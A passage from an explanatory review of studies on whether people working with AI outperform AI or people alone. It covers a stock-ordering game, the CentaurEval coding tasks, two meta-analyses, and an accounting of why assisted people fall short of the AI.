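Players who could only advise the language model sent it similar comments about demand and seasons, yet scored 0.464, no better than the language model alone. Either the model used the guidance poorly, or a comment every four periods came too late or was too vague. Baek and colleagues say a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance could narrow or reverse the gap.

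### How many players gained

The average gain doesn't show that any individual beat both their own solo score and the AI's. Nobody played the same instance both with and without the language model, so the researchers calculated the smallest share of players who must have beaten both scores.

Suppose that 70% of people without the language model would score 0.5 or less, even after raising any score below the AI's to match it. If only 30% of people with the language model score 0.5 or less, then at least 40% of people must score above 0.5 with the model when neither they nor the AI would do so alone. The researchers try every possible cut-off and report the largest difference.

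| Instance | Average individual gain (95% CI) | Smallest share who gained (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 (0.004 to 0.091) | 60.5% (36.0 to 80.5) |
| 2 (blazer) | −0.012 (−0.037 to 0.009) | 30.2% (12.0 to 58.0) |
| 3 (missing orders) | 0.022 (−0.034 to 0.074) | 35.9% (15.6 to 66.0) |

Baek and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of people gained on every instance, but the evidence is strong only for the first instance. Each group had about 21 players, and the largest of many noisy differences is nearly always above zero, even if nobody gained. An interval that excludes zero is therefore weaker evidence here than usual.

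Luck in the language model's output also inflates the shares. Its recommendations vary from run to run, but the method compares players with its average score, so a player who copied every recommendation would beat that average about half the time. On the blazer instance, 70% of people without the language model scored at or below the AI's average. If everyone with the language model had copied it, only about 50% of them would have done so, and the method would have shown at least 20% gaining, not far below the reported 30%. None of this undermines the average result, because good and bad runs cancel out over many players.

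### A "human alone" arm that had advice

The people in the "human alone" arm could see the formula's recommendation in every period. Baek and colleagues defend this as the status quo, since many companies already give their managers such recommendations. It is the right baseline for a company deciding whether to add a language model to that arrangement. Similarly, doctors in the human-alone arm of a diagnosis trial could use reference works.

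This narrows the claim. The experiment shows that people and a language model, both advised by a formula, did better together than either did without the other. If we count the formula as part of the AI, the study has no human-alone arm, only people with less or more AI assistance.

Unaided people might have scored higher or lower than 0.466. The formula probably helped on routine orders, but it gave bad advice when orders went missing, and some players may have followed that advice. Unaided people would have had to score about 0.07 higher than people with the formula to overturn the main result. That seems unlikely, but only an extra arm of unaided people could rule it out.

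The AI-alone baseline could have been a little stronger. The researchers tested several ways of combining the formula and the language model, without people, on 1,320 problems. Letting the model override the formula was best overall, but when deliveries were predictable, having the model forecast demand and the formula calculate the order worked better. On H&M products, that arrangement scored 0.537, against 0.525 for the one used in the classroom. This 0.012 difference is much smaller than the human-AI team's lead of 0.05.

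A more capable model is a bigger threat to the result, since it might notice the missing orders by itself and leave people less to correct. There is a hint of this in the blazer instance, where the AI did well and the average individual gain was slightly negative. The players were also class volunteers whose scores did not affect their grades, and they left 20 of the 207 planned games unfinished. Professional stock managers might add more to the model's work, or might trust it less.

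### Coding tasks that agents almost always fail

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) uses programming tasks meant to need both a person and an AI. The researchers started from a basic programming problem and added obstacles for the AI, such as vague requirements, diagrams, poorly documented old code or unstated business rules. To slow down people working alone, they added tedious parts and algorithms that most courses don't teach.

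They made 45 task templates, each of which a program could turn into many versions of a task, and kept a template only if coding agents (language models that write, run and revise code) nearly always failed it. Claude Sonnet 4 could solve at most 1 of 20 versions, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 1 of 10 each. The researchers also deliberately made the task descriptions wordy so that language models would find them harder to follow.

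The 45 participants were students and recent graduates, with an average age of 21, who all regularly used AI coding tools. Each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, running Claude Sonnet 4, with an hour for each task. For the AI-alone arm, a script gave Copilot the task and returned the results of the visible tests so that it could try again. The script ran on 450 versions of the tasks and with five models, of which Claude Sonnet 4 did best. A solution passed only if it met every hidden test of correctness and speed.

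| Condition | Tasks passed | Pass rate (95% CI) | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 3 of 450 | 0.67% (0.23 to 1.94) | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone, with a researcher fixing technical faults such as missing software | 13 of 450 | 2.89% (1.70 to 4.88) | 30% |
| People alone | 17 of 90 | 18.89% (12.1 to 28.2) | 34% |
| People with Copilot | 28 of 90 | 31.11% (22.5 to 41.3) | 50% |

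The gain over people alone is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but it is based on few tasks. A sign test gives this p-value when 13 pairs of results favour Copilot and two favour working alone. The gain came mostly from harder tasks. Pass rates rose from 37% to 43% on easy tasks, from 13% to 27% on medium ones and from 7% to 23% on hard ones.

The pass rates understate what the agent could do. Claude Sonnet 4 with technical faults fixed passed close to the same share of tests as people alone. The agent also did less work by itself, using about half a million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per task, compared with 2.2 million when a person worked with it. But allowing ten attempts per task raised its pass rate only to 3.1%, or 4.2% with faults fixed, so more attempts would not have closed the gap.

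Luo and colleagues describe one successful collaboration in detail. The task was to remove matching pairs from a grid, after which the remaining pieces shift and form new matches. The instructions didn't fully explain how pieces shift when a column empties, and referred to an old program that was correct but far too slow.

1. The agent copied the old program's slow method, got some of the shifting rules wrong and failed.
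2. The participant told it to ignore that method and simply remove any pair it could find, until none remained.
3. This was still too slow, because the program searched the whole grid after every move. The agent suggested keeping a list of the places that each move had affected and checking only those.
4. The participant agreed, and the agent wrote about 200 lines of code. The participant found most of the remaining bugs, the agent fixed them, and the program passed.

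The person saw that the old code was misleading, and the agent supplied the faster method and did most of the work. Other pairs failed because the person accepted the agent's mistaken reading of the task, or let it work on the wrong approach for over 40 minutes before checking.

### What tasks chosen for collaboration can show

The CentaurEval researchers had already rejected any template that the AI could often solve, so people working with the AI were almost certain to beat the AI alone. The only real question was whether people did better with Copilot than without it, which is weak complementarity.

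Selecting tasks this way can make developers with AI outperform both developers alone and AI alone, even if they do worse than AI alone on the full set of tasks. Suppose a company has 1,000 programming tasks, of which an agent solves 700 and developers alone solve 430. Developers with the agent solve 600 of the agent's 700, because they sometimes spoil its work, and 60 of the 300 it fails. Their total of 660 is below the agent's 700. If a researcher keeps only the 300 tasks that the agent fails, the agent scores 0, developers alone solve perhaps 30, and developers with the agent solve 60.

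We therefore can't tell from the 31% pass rate whether people and agents together beat agents alone on ordinary programming work. Testing that would require a sample of the tasks developers receive, including the many that an agent can finish by itself.

Participants gave the tasks 4.07 out of 5 for how well they reflected real-world challenges, and real requirements are often vague. But most participants were students, and a working developer could ask the client what a vague requirement means. Even if the obstacles are realistic, the mixture of tasks may not be. One published example is a textbook exercise, counting the numbers up to a limit that read the same in both directions in binary, with a description that the researchers lengthened to confuse language models.

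The results show that people working with a mid-2025 agent solved some tasks more often than either did alone. The agent alone nearly always failed these tasks, and people alone usually failed them. The results also help explain how a person can contribute, by working out what the task is before the agent starts.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may solve some of these tasks without human help. They tested models available in Copilot in July 2025, which did not include GPT-5 or o3. The 450 versions are public, so researchers can run newer agents on the same tasks. As with o1-preview on the diagnostic cases, a fair comparison would also need scores from people working with the newer agents.

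### How the two studies differ from those the AI won

| Task | AI alone compared with people alone | What people knew that the AI didn't | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 | Far ahead | Nothing about the case | Below the AI |
| Chest X-rays | Ahead | The patient's history, in some conditions | Below the AI |
| Symptom scenarios | Far ahead | Whatever they left out of their messages | Below the AI |
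| Bail decisions | Behind or unclear, depending on the costs of errors | What came up at the hearing | About the same as the judge alone |
| Ordering stock | About level | Nothing about the product | Above both |
| Selected coding tasks | Far behind | Nothing in the task files | Above both |

The clearest difference between these two studies and the others is how strong the AI was relative to people. It was not far ahead of people in either study, so they had less to lose by overruling it. A close match isn't enough, though. GPT-4 was only slightly better than doctors at management decisions, and doctors using it matched its performance but did not exceed it. An algorithm no better than the judge didn't improve bail decisions either.

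People's private information explains less than we might expect. Radiologists had patient histories that the classifier never saw, and still scored below it. Stock managers in the game had the same sales figures and product descriptions as the language model, and won. The coders had no extra information either, but they were better at working out what an unclear request meant.

Overlapping errors matter in both studies, but neither study allows a count of who was right on which case. In the stock-ordering study, no period has a single right answer. In the coding study, the agent solved so few tasks that always picking a correct solution when either the person or the agent had one would have passed at most about 20% of tasks, or 22% with technical faults fixed. People working with the agent passed 31%, so they probably produced solutions together that neither would have found separately. The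 interval around 31% is wide, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Programming and stock control also give feedback along the way. When a test fails, the programmer learns that the agent's approach is wrong, and when an order doesn't arrive, the player learns that the recommendation was based on a wrong count. A written medical case gives no such feedback when the model's diagnosis is wrong. Feedback may partly explain why people in these two studies could tell when to overrule the AI, but neither study varied it.

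Dividing the work can't be the whole explanation. The successful coders often divided it, with the person settling the requirements and the agent writing the code. But in the stock game, players who only advised the language model while it did the ordering did worse than players who went over the same decisions as the model and had the final say.

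## What the pooled studies show

Researchers use meta-analysis to learn whether people with AI usually do better or worse than the AI alone. A meta-analysis converts the results of many experiments to one scale and averages them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have published two, one mostly on older AI and one on generative AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is one comparison on one measure, so an experiment with three kinds of assistance and two measures contributes six. Most of the AI systems were classifiers or other predictive models, and 65 of the effect sizes came from mock systems whose answers the researchers had scripted.

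The second, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and shares almost no experiments with the first. AI agents did most of the work:

1. The researchers assembled 1,759 papers from two databases and twelve earlier reviews.
2. An agent followed citations to and from the papers that qualified, which brought in 15,495 records.
3. A second agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403.
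4. A third agent read the full papers, kept 420, and extracted the scores and sample sizes.

The software repeats these steps on a schedule, so the averages will change. The figures below come from the run of 26 October 2026.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | AutoAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 106 | 451, of which 54 measured the AI alone |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 include the AI alone |
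| Humans with AI against humans alone (95% CI) | g = 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Humans with AI against the better of the two alone (95% CI) | g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

Both studies found weak complementarity on average, and neither found strong complementarity.

### What the sizes mean

By convention, a Hedges' g of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. On a test where unaided people average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a gain of about 5 points. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the same g would be a gain of less than 3 points.

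The negative figures compare assisted people with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Unassisted people did better than the AI in 121 of the 370 effect sizes in the 2024 study. Assisted people were ahead of the AI alone by 0.30 on average, though the interval ran from −0.03 to 0.62. Both studies probably overstate the shortfall a little, because the better of two measured scores tends to be too high by chance.

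### How much the results vary

The averages combine very different results. The I² statistic estimates the share of variation between results that chance differences between samples don't explain. In the 2024 study, I² was 93.8% for the gain over humans alone and 97.7% for the shortfall. In AutoAnalysis, the figures were 92.9% and 93.8%. Nearly all the variation therefore reflects real differences between experiments.

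The 2024 study also estimated how widely the true effects vary, which I² doesn't show. Measured against the better of humans alone and AI alone, the effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average shortfall. If they follow a bell curve centred on −0.23, about 42% are above zero. The raw results are similar. In 140 of 315 effect sizes (44%) from decision tasks scored by accuracy, people with AI did better than both people alone and AI alone. The average alone is therefore of little use for predicting the result on a particular task.

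The size of the newer shortfall also depends on a few experiments. Leaving out 8 outliers among the 54 experiments with an AI-alone score shrinks the shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still clearly below zero.

### Why so few of the newer results include the AI alone

The 2024 study by Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that measured all three conditions. AutoAnalysis required only humans alone and humans with AI, and recorded the AI's own score where the original researchers reported it, which they did for 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes (9%). Vaccaro and colleagues had noted that the few generative-AI studies measuring performance tended to leave out the AI-alone condition.

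The average gain in AutoAnalysis (0.53) covers all 451 experiments, but the average shortfall (−0.35) covers only the 54 with an AI-alone score.

Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that those 54 experiments may differ systematically from the rest, but nobody knows in which direction. Researchers might add an AI-alone condition mainly when they expect the AI to do well, which would make the shortfall larger than it is across all tasks. Or they might leave it out when they suspect that the AI would beat their participants, which would make the shortfall smaller. The choice of tasks raises the same doubt. A reviewer pointed out, in Nature Human Behaviour's review file on the first study, that researchers tend to study tasks that AI can do well.

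### Who was better alone

To explain the variation, both studies looked for moderators, features of an experiment that are associated with larger or smaller effects. The strongest moderator was whether the people or the AI did better alone.

In the 2024 study, people with AI did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger, and better than people alone by 0.46 when the people were stronger. AI also improved people's performance more when it was stronger than they were (0.74, against 0.40). Based on these figures, people using a stronger AI closed roughly 58% of the gap between their performance alone and the AI's, which is in the range of the later diagnosis trials. The estimate is rough because each average weights the experiments differently.

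When people alone did better than the AI alone, the AI's advice still helped them on average. This is less surprising than it looks, because the better of the two is then people alone, so strong and weak complementarity are the same test. The figures of 0.46 and 0.40 differ only because of how the analysis weights experiments, and a separate analysis of the 121 effect sizes from these cases gives 0.39 for both. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the study provides little evidence about AIs that take advice from people.

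AutoAnalysis also found that AI helped people more when it was stronger than they were (p = 0.007). When the people were stronger, people with AI did not beat people alone by a wide margin. Helping people is enough for strong complementarity in those cases, so the newer evidence for it is weaker there than the 2024 study suggested.

### Fake reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrated the 2024 pattern with an experiment from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). Online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, identified birds from photographs or classified satellite images, with about 25 workers per condition for each task.

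| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Satellite images | about 90% | 73% | No significant difference from people alone |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it. Malone says in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better than the AI probably know better when to trust it.

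The experiment only partly supports this explanation. The "AI" was a mock system that got 22 of 30 answers right, although the workers were told it was 90% accurate. Its mistakes were concentrated in two groups of cases. For birds, it got 3 of 5 wrens and 4 of 5 woodpeckers wrong, but only 1 of the other 20 birds.

Some workers saw only the AI's answers, while others also saw warnings about where it tended to fail. The scores of 69% and 90% match those of workers who saw the warnings, who gained about 14 and 8 points over unaided workers. Workers who saw only the AI's answers did not do significantly better than unaided workers on either task, and did significantly worse on the woodpeckers. The workers in the bird result overruled the AI after a warning, so the result doesn't show that stronger people know by themselves when to do so. Even with the warning, their gain over unaided workers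 was only just significant (p = 0.048).

The satellite task does not fit the average pattern. People were much better at it than the AI, but the AI's help did not significantly raise their overall score. Cabrera and colleagues think the people had little room to improve and could already spot the AI's mistakes.

The warnings could have helped far more with the reviews. The AI was wrong about 3 of 5 very short reviews and 4 of 5 reviews with many exclamation marks. A worker who reversed the AI's answer whenever a warning appeared, and followed it otherwise, would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right (87%). But the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the flagged reviews. Workers gained by following the AI on the other reviews, perhaps because the warnings made its mistakes seem more predictable.

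### Decisions, creation and division of labour

The 2024 study separated decision tasks, in which people choose an option or give a number, from creation tasks, in which they produce something open-ended such as text. AutoAnalysis also looked at both types of task, and at whether people and AI handled different parts of a task.

| Feature | 2024 meta-analysis | AutoAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI stronger alone | Larger gain over people alone, but a shortfall against the AI | Larger gain over people alone |
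| Decisions or creation | −0.27 for decisions and 0.19 for creation, against the better of the two | AI's lead over people larger for decisions |
| Divided labour | 0.22 with it and −0.24 without, not a significant difference | Better results against both benchmarks |

Only the link between a stronger AI and a larger gain over people alone clearly held in both studies.

The 2024 result for creation tasks is based on 34 effect sizes, and its interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero, but the difference from decision tasks was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines an idea, which people may supply, with routine filling-in, which AI can do. For AutoAnalysis, they report that the AI was well ahead of people on decisions but about level on creation. That gap would leave more room for assisted people to fall behind the AI on decisions, but it does not show strong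 complementarity on creation tasks.

The evidence on division of labour in the 2024 study came from only three experiments. In one, physical therapists gave feedback to an AI that assessed patients, and together they were right 93% of the time, against 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, an AI classified the images it was more confident about and left the rest to people. Together they reached 84%, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited AI-written summaries. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 for summaries people wrote alone.

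AutoAnalysis found that dividing the work between people and AI was associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.005) and better results relative to whichever of the two did better alone (p = 0.031). The second result is weak evidence because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. They also found larger gains over people alone when the AI explained its answers, but explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 study.

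These patterns don't show cause, because nobody randomly assigned experiments to have a stronger AI or a divided task. The features also overlap, so if AIs tend to be stronger in decision tasks, a difference between decision and creation tasks may come from whether the human or the AI was stronger. Both studies tested each feature separately, which can't isolate its effect. Researchers who divide the work may also have studied the task more closely and built a better tool.

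The 2024 study's results by year show how an apparent trend can mislead. Compared with the better of humans alone and AI alone, the average for humans with AI was −0.56 for papers from 2020, −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues described this rise as a possible sign of progress. The newer average of −0.35 does not continue it, although that average covers a different kind of AI.

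### Limits of the pooled evidence

Both studies left out unpublished work and papers not in English. If journals prefer positive results, the published average will be too high. One sign of this bias is that small experiments show larger effects than big ones, since a small experiment needs a large effect to be statistically significant. Both studies found this pattern for the gain over people alone, so 0.64 and 0.53 may be inflated. Neither found clear evidence of it for the shortfall, and a preference for positive results would mean the true shortfall is larger than the published one.

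Requiring peer review also delays the evidence, so AutoAnalysis probably reflects earlier language models more than those available in late 2026.

The agents could have missed papers or misread them. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves as a sanity check. An agent built on another company's model then checked its own samples of 30. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These results are mostly reassuring, but finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of papers.

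Missed papers are harder to detect. The screening agent rejected about 13,000 records. If 1% of those were eligible, AutoAnalysis would be missing about 130 papers, nearly a third as many as it included. A random check of 30 rejected records would then have a 74% chance of finding none of them. The researchers also warn that models from different companies may make the same mistakes.

Finally, g puts speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale, though they aren't equally valuable. An AI alone usually finishes in seconds, so it would beat people with AI by a wide margin on any measure of speed, however good their work was. A hospital that cares about missed diagnoses can't tell from the average g how much of the shortfall is in accuracy.

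## Why people with AI do worse than the AI alone

When AI alone does better than people alone, people using the AI usually score below it. Comparing who was right on each case shows which cases they lose points on, but the reasons are harder to identify because few studies change one possible cause while holding the others fixed.

### An accounting identity

Suppose that people answer each case, see the AI's answer and then answer again. Every case belongs to one of four groups, and the letters stand for each group's share of all cases:

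- B: the person's first answer and the AI's answer are both right
- P: only the person is right
- Q: only the AI is right
- N: neither is right

The AI alone scores A = B + Q. Write u for the uptake rate and s for the harmful switch rate. If people keep every answer in B and gain nothing in N, their final score is:

T = B + P(1 − s) + Qu

Subtracting the AI's score gives:

T − A = P(1 − s) − Q(1 − u)

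P(1 − s) is the share of cases in which people kept their right answer when the AI was wrong. Q(1 − u) is the share in which people didn't use the AI's right answer. For the insurer's assessors in the earlier example, P was 9%, s was one-third, Q was 24% and u was 37.5%. The formula gives 6 − 15 = −9 points, the gap between their 76% and the tool's 85%.

The identity rests on four assumptions:

- Each answer is simply right or wrong. A rubric that gives marks for reasoning doesn't fit.
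- People never abandon an answer that the AI agrees with and that is right.
- People never find the right answer when they and the AI were both wrong. A conversation with a chatbot can break this assumption.
- The advice people saw is the same output that the researchers scored as the AI alone.

People might have tried harder on their first answers without an AI. That would affect a comparison with people alone, but it doesn't matter here because all the quantities come from the same set of answers.

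P(1 − s) can't be negative, so under these assumptions people do worse than the AI only when they don't use some of its right answers. Following its wrong advice can't make them do worse than the AI, because the AI got those cases wrong too. Over-reliance does remove their chance of beating the AI. Someone who copies every answer has u = 1 and s = 1, and matches the AI's accuracy.

People with AI do better than the AI alone only if their uptake rate is above 1 − P(1 − s)/Q. For the assessors, this threshold is 75%, twice their actual rate.

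### The nephrology trial

In Bentegeac and colleagues' trial, participants gave a diagnosis and then saw a suggestion from GPT-5. They left 93 of 178 right suggestions unused. They had 69 right first answers and lost one of them to a wrong suggestion. Even if GPT-5 had been wrong in all 69 of those cases, the 68 right answers participants kept would not have made up for the 93 they missed, and they would have finished 25 answers behind GPT-5 alone.

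The true shortfall was larger, because GPT-5 must have got some of the 69 right too. Those 69 were 25.4% of the AI group's first answers, so there were about 272 evaluations. If GPT-5 was right in 77.1% of them, as it was when working alone, it was right in about 210. Subtracting the 178 that only GPT-5 got right leaves about 32 that both got right, and therefore 37 that only the participant got right. The identity then gives 36 − 93 = −57 answers, or −21 points. The reported gap was 19.6 points, and the small difference suggests that participants found about three right diagnoses that neither they nor GPT-5 had at first.

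On these figures, participants needed an uptake rate of about 80% to match GPT-5, but reached 48%. The scoring should have made uptake easy, because a diagnosis counted if it was among the three a participant listed. People could often add GPT-5's suggestion without giving up their own favourite.

A similar calculation shows how hard it can be to match the AI on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) gave online participants and GPT-5-mini questions on general knowledge, long documents and spotting deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority vote of the participants on 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9%. If that share refers to the same majority votes, only the model was right on 27.9%. To match the model, people who kept all their own right answers would still have had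 to switch to its answer on more than 68% of the questions that only it got right.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The simplest explanation is that people can't tell which of the AI's answers are right. Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people both to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the distinction. A physician could recognise the better diagnosis and still not write it down, but most studies record only people's final decisions.

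In the question-answering games of *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI was more likely to be right when its explanation showed an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning. People's trust instead varied with surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. This only suggests a cause, because nobody randomized the explanations.

*Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports a more direct test, using laboratory experiments with maths questions on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still expected it to do well on questions that were easy for people, even after seeing its actual performance many times. Making the AI seem less human reduced over-adoption. These experiments isolate a false belief about where the AI is strong, but they measure predictions and adoption, not the accuracy of finished work.

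Another experiment varied the confidence that the AI displayed. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that people followed an overconfident AI too often and an underconfident one too rarely, and that the collaboration gave worse results in both cases. People struggled to notice that the confidence was misleading, and trusted the AI about as much as people who saw accurate figures did. The experiment isolates misleading confidence as one cause of bad reliance, but doesn't show how much of the shortfall remains when the confidence is accurate.

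Software also has trouble telling good answers from bad. Xu and colleagues wrote rules that chose between the person's answer and the model's based on how confident each was. The rules improved on the model alone by 0.4 percentage points, partly because GPT-5-mini was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

### Filtering advice through a first opinion

Physicians often describe checking the AI against what they already know. In *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 American physicians after they worked through three mock cases with GPT-4. The physicians used their own knowledge and experience to decide which parts of the chatbot's output mattered, a role the researchers called "physician as filter". Their trust in an answer depended on how much they knew about the subject, and they were more wary when the chatbot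 gave no references.

Such a filter works worst where the AI could help most. In the cases that make up Q, physicians have just reached a wrong answer using their own knowledge, and they then use the same knowledge to judge the right one. Bentegeac and colleagues cite these interviews to explain why their participants left so many right suggestions unused. The interviews make this explanation plausible, but they didn't measure accuracy, and people can be mistaken about their own reasoning.

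Everett and colleagues came closest to testing whether committing to a first answer is the main obstacle, by randomizing whether physicians saw the model's answer before or after giving their own. If it were, physicians who saw the model's answer first should have done much better, but their overall lead was small enough to be chance. Their lead was clearer on the final diagnosis and next steps, so the order may matter for the decisions that affect a patient most.

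The order is only part of the explanation. Physicians who see the AI's answer first still judge it by what they know, so the trial tested the effect of committing to an answer without removing that judgment. The physicians who answered first also did not simply ignore the model. Fourteen of the 43 in that group typed nothing beyond the required case and answers, and Everett and colleagues report that all 14 still changed something after reading its analysis.

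### Searching and prompting

Goh and colleagues suspected that physicians got little from GPT-4 because they gave it too little to work with. Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, checked this against the chat logs from the two GPT-4 trials on diagnosis and management. They sorted 95 diagnostic cases and 158 management cases by how much of the vignette the physician had entered:

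- **Copy-paster:** the whole case
- **Selective copy-paster:** chosen sections of it
- **Summarizer:** a summary in the physician's own words
- **Searcher:** short queries, as in a search engine

Copy-pasting and searching were the most common approaches, so physicians pasted in whole cases more often than Chen's comments to The Star had suggested. In interviews, some of the others said they thought a long case would overwhelm the chatbot, and one said they summarized because pasting felt like outsourcing the thinking. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, which studied chest pain, reports a similar mixture of pasted cases and questions about guidelines.

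Siden and colleagues expected physicians to score higher when they gave the chatbot more of the case, but no approach did better than the others. This counts against the search-engine explanation, but not decisively, because the physicians chose their own approach. They may have pasted in the cases they found hardest, which would hide a benefit. The researchers also couldn't reliably classify what physicians had asked the chatbot to do with the case. They suggest that structured prompts may matter more than the amount of text.

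In the nephrology trial, people with AI did much worse than the AI alone, even though nobody wrote a prompt. Poor prompting may still add to a shortfall, as it did for members of the public who left out symptoms. Measuring how much it adds would require a trial that randomizes people to either type their own questions or see a fixed answer to the same case.

### Too much weight on one's own view

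People might undervalue the AI's evidence or overvalue their own. Either mistake leads them to reject the AI's correct answers, so their final answers alone can't show which mistake they made.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) separated them with a fact-checking experiment in a revised version of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They showed 1,501 American adults 30 statements each, along with GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true. They had calibrated the probabilities, so about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. Participants could search the web, earned money for accuracy and learned the right answer after each statement.

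Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and following GPT-4o would have made them right 73.3% of the time. When GPT-4o put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while following it would have been no better than chance. But they would have done better by following it whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%.

Participants were overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. In a further experiment, new participants judged some statements with GPT-4o's probability and others without it. The researchers estimated from the difference that people gave GPT-4o's probability about the right weight but gave too much weight to their own evidence.

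Suppose that true and false statements are equally common. A participant searches and finds evidence that justifies a 40% probability that a statement is true, but she puts the probability at 25%. The AI, using separate evidence, gives a probability of 70%. Combining 40% with 70% by Bayes' rule gives 61%, so she should answer "true". Combining 25% with 70% gives 44%, so she answers "false", even though she has given the AI's evidence its full weight.

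The radiologists who read chest X-rays showed a different pattern. They gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.88, and they also ignored the overlap between the two. Both results may be right, since the tasks and the people differ, but they call for different remedies. Better information about the AI's accuracy might help someone who undervalues it, but someone who is too sure of a bad hunch needs to learn how often those hunches are wrong.

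The fact-checking study isolates overconfidence better than any of the medical trials, but it relies on a model that assumes all participants combine evidence in the same way. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also compare people's answers with the best combination of their stated probabilities and GPT-4o's, which doesn't require that model. From this comparison, they attribute at least 7.7% of the wrong answers to mistakes in combining evidence.

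### Following wrong advice

People do follow incorrect suggestions from an AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. It fell less among more experienced radiologists.

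The researchers controlled the suggestions, so this design isolates the effect of wrong advice. But an AI that gave those suggestions would have scored zero on the same cases, so the radiologists still did better than it. Following wrong advice explains why a team fails to beat the AI, and why it may do worse than people alone. It can't explain the nephrology gap, because participants lost only one answer that way.

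### Less effort

An accurate AI may also lead people to stop thinking, which would shrink P, the share of cases in which they could have corrected it. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and judged them less accurately than recruiters with a deliberately weaker AI.

In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, the economist Jason Collins questions how firm that result is. He says the preregistration highlighted a measure based on the recruiters' confidence, not their decisions to interview. On the confidence measure, recruiters with the weaker AI did better by a margin that was only just significant after adding some controls. Collins could not check the preregistration because it was under embargo.

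In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o rated it certain to be true than when it gave a probability of 50%. They were also less likely to look things up. But Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that this made only a small difference to the quality of the evidence people gathered, so the reduced effort lowered accuracy only slightly on that task. It could lower accuracy more on longer work, where there is more to skip.

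### Fear of blame

A physician who follows a chatbot and harms a patient may worry about a lawsuit or about what colleagues will think. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues randomly assigned 276 clinicians to read about a physician who used no generative AI, used it as the main decision tool or used it to verify a decision. On a seven-point scale of clinical skill, the clinicians gave the physician who relied mainly on AI an average of 3.79, compared with 5.93 for the one who used none. The rating dropped less when the physician used AI only for verification.

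The experiment shows that physicians have a reputational reason to limit their use of AI. It didn't measure legal liability or whether fear of blame led anyone to reject a correct answer. Participants in the vignette trials had no patient to harm and no colleague watching, yet many didn't use correct answers from the AI, so fear of blame can't be the main cause there. It may matter more in hospitals. It can also lead people to follow a recommendation, as Albright found with bail judges who could blame a lenient one.

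The table compares the seven explanations.

| Explanation | Most direct test | Suggestive evidence | Can it explain the nephrology gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can't tell which answers are right | Experiments on displayed confidence and on beliefs about ChatGPT | *AI, Take the Wheel* | Probably in part |
| They filter advice through a first opinion | Everett and colleagues, inconclusive overall | Kerman and colleagues | Probably in part |
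| They search or prompt poorly | None | Siden and colleagues, mostly against | No, nobody wrote a prompt |
| They overweight their own view | Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky | The chest X-ray study | Possibly |
| They follow wrong advice | Dratsch's mammography experiment | *AI, Take the Wheel* | No, it cost one answer |
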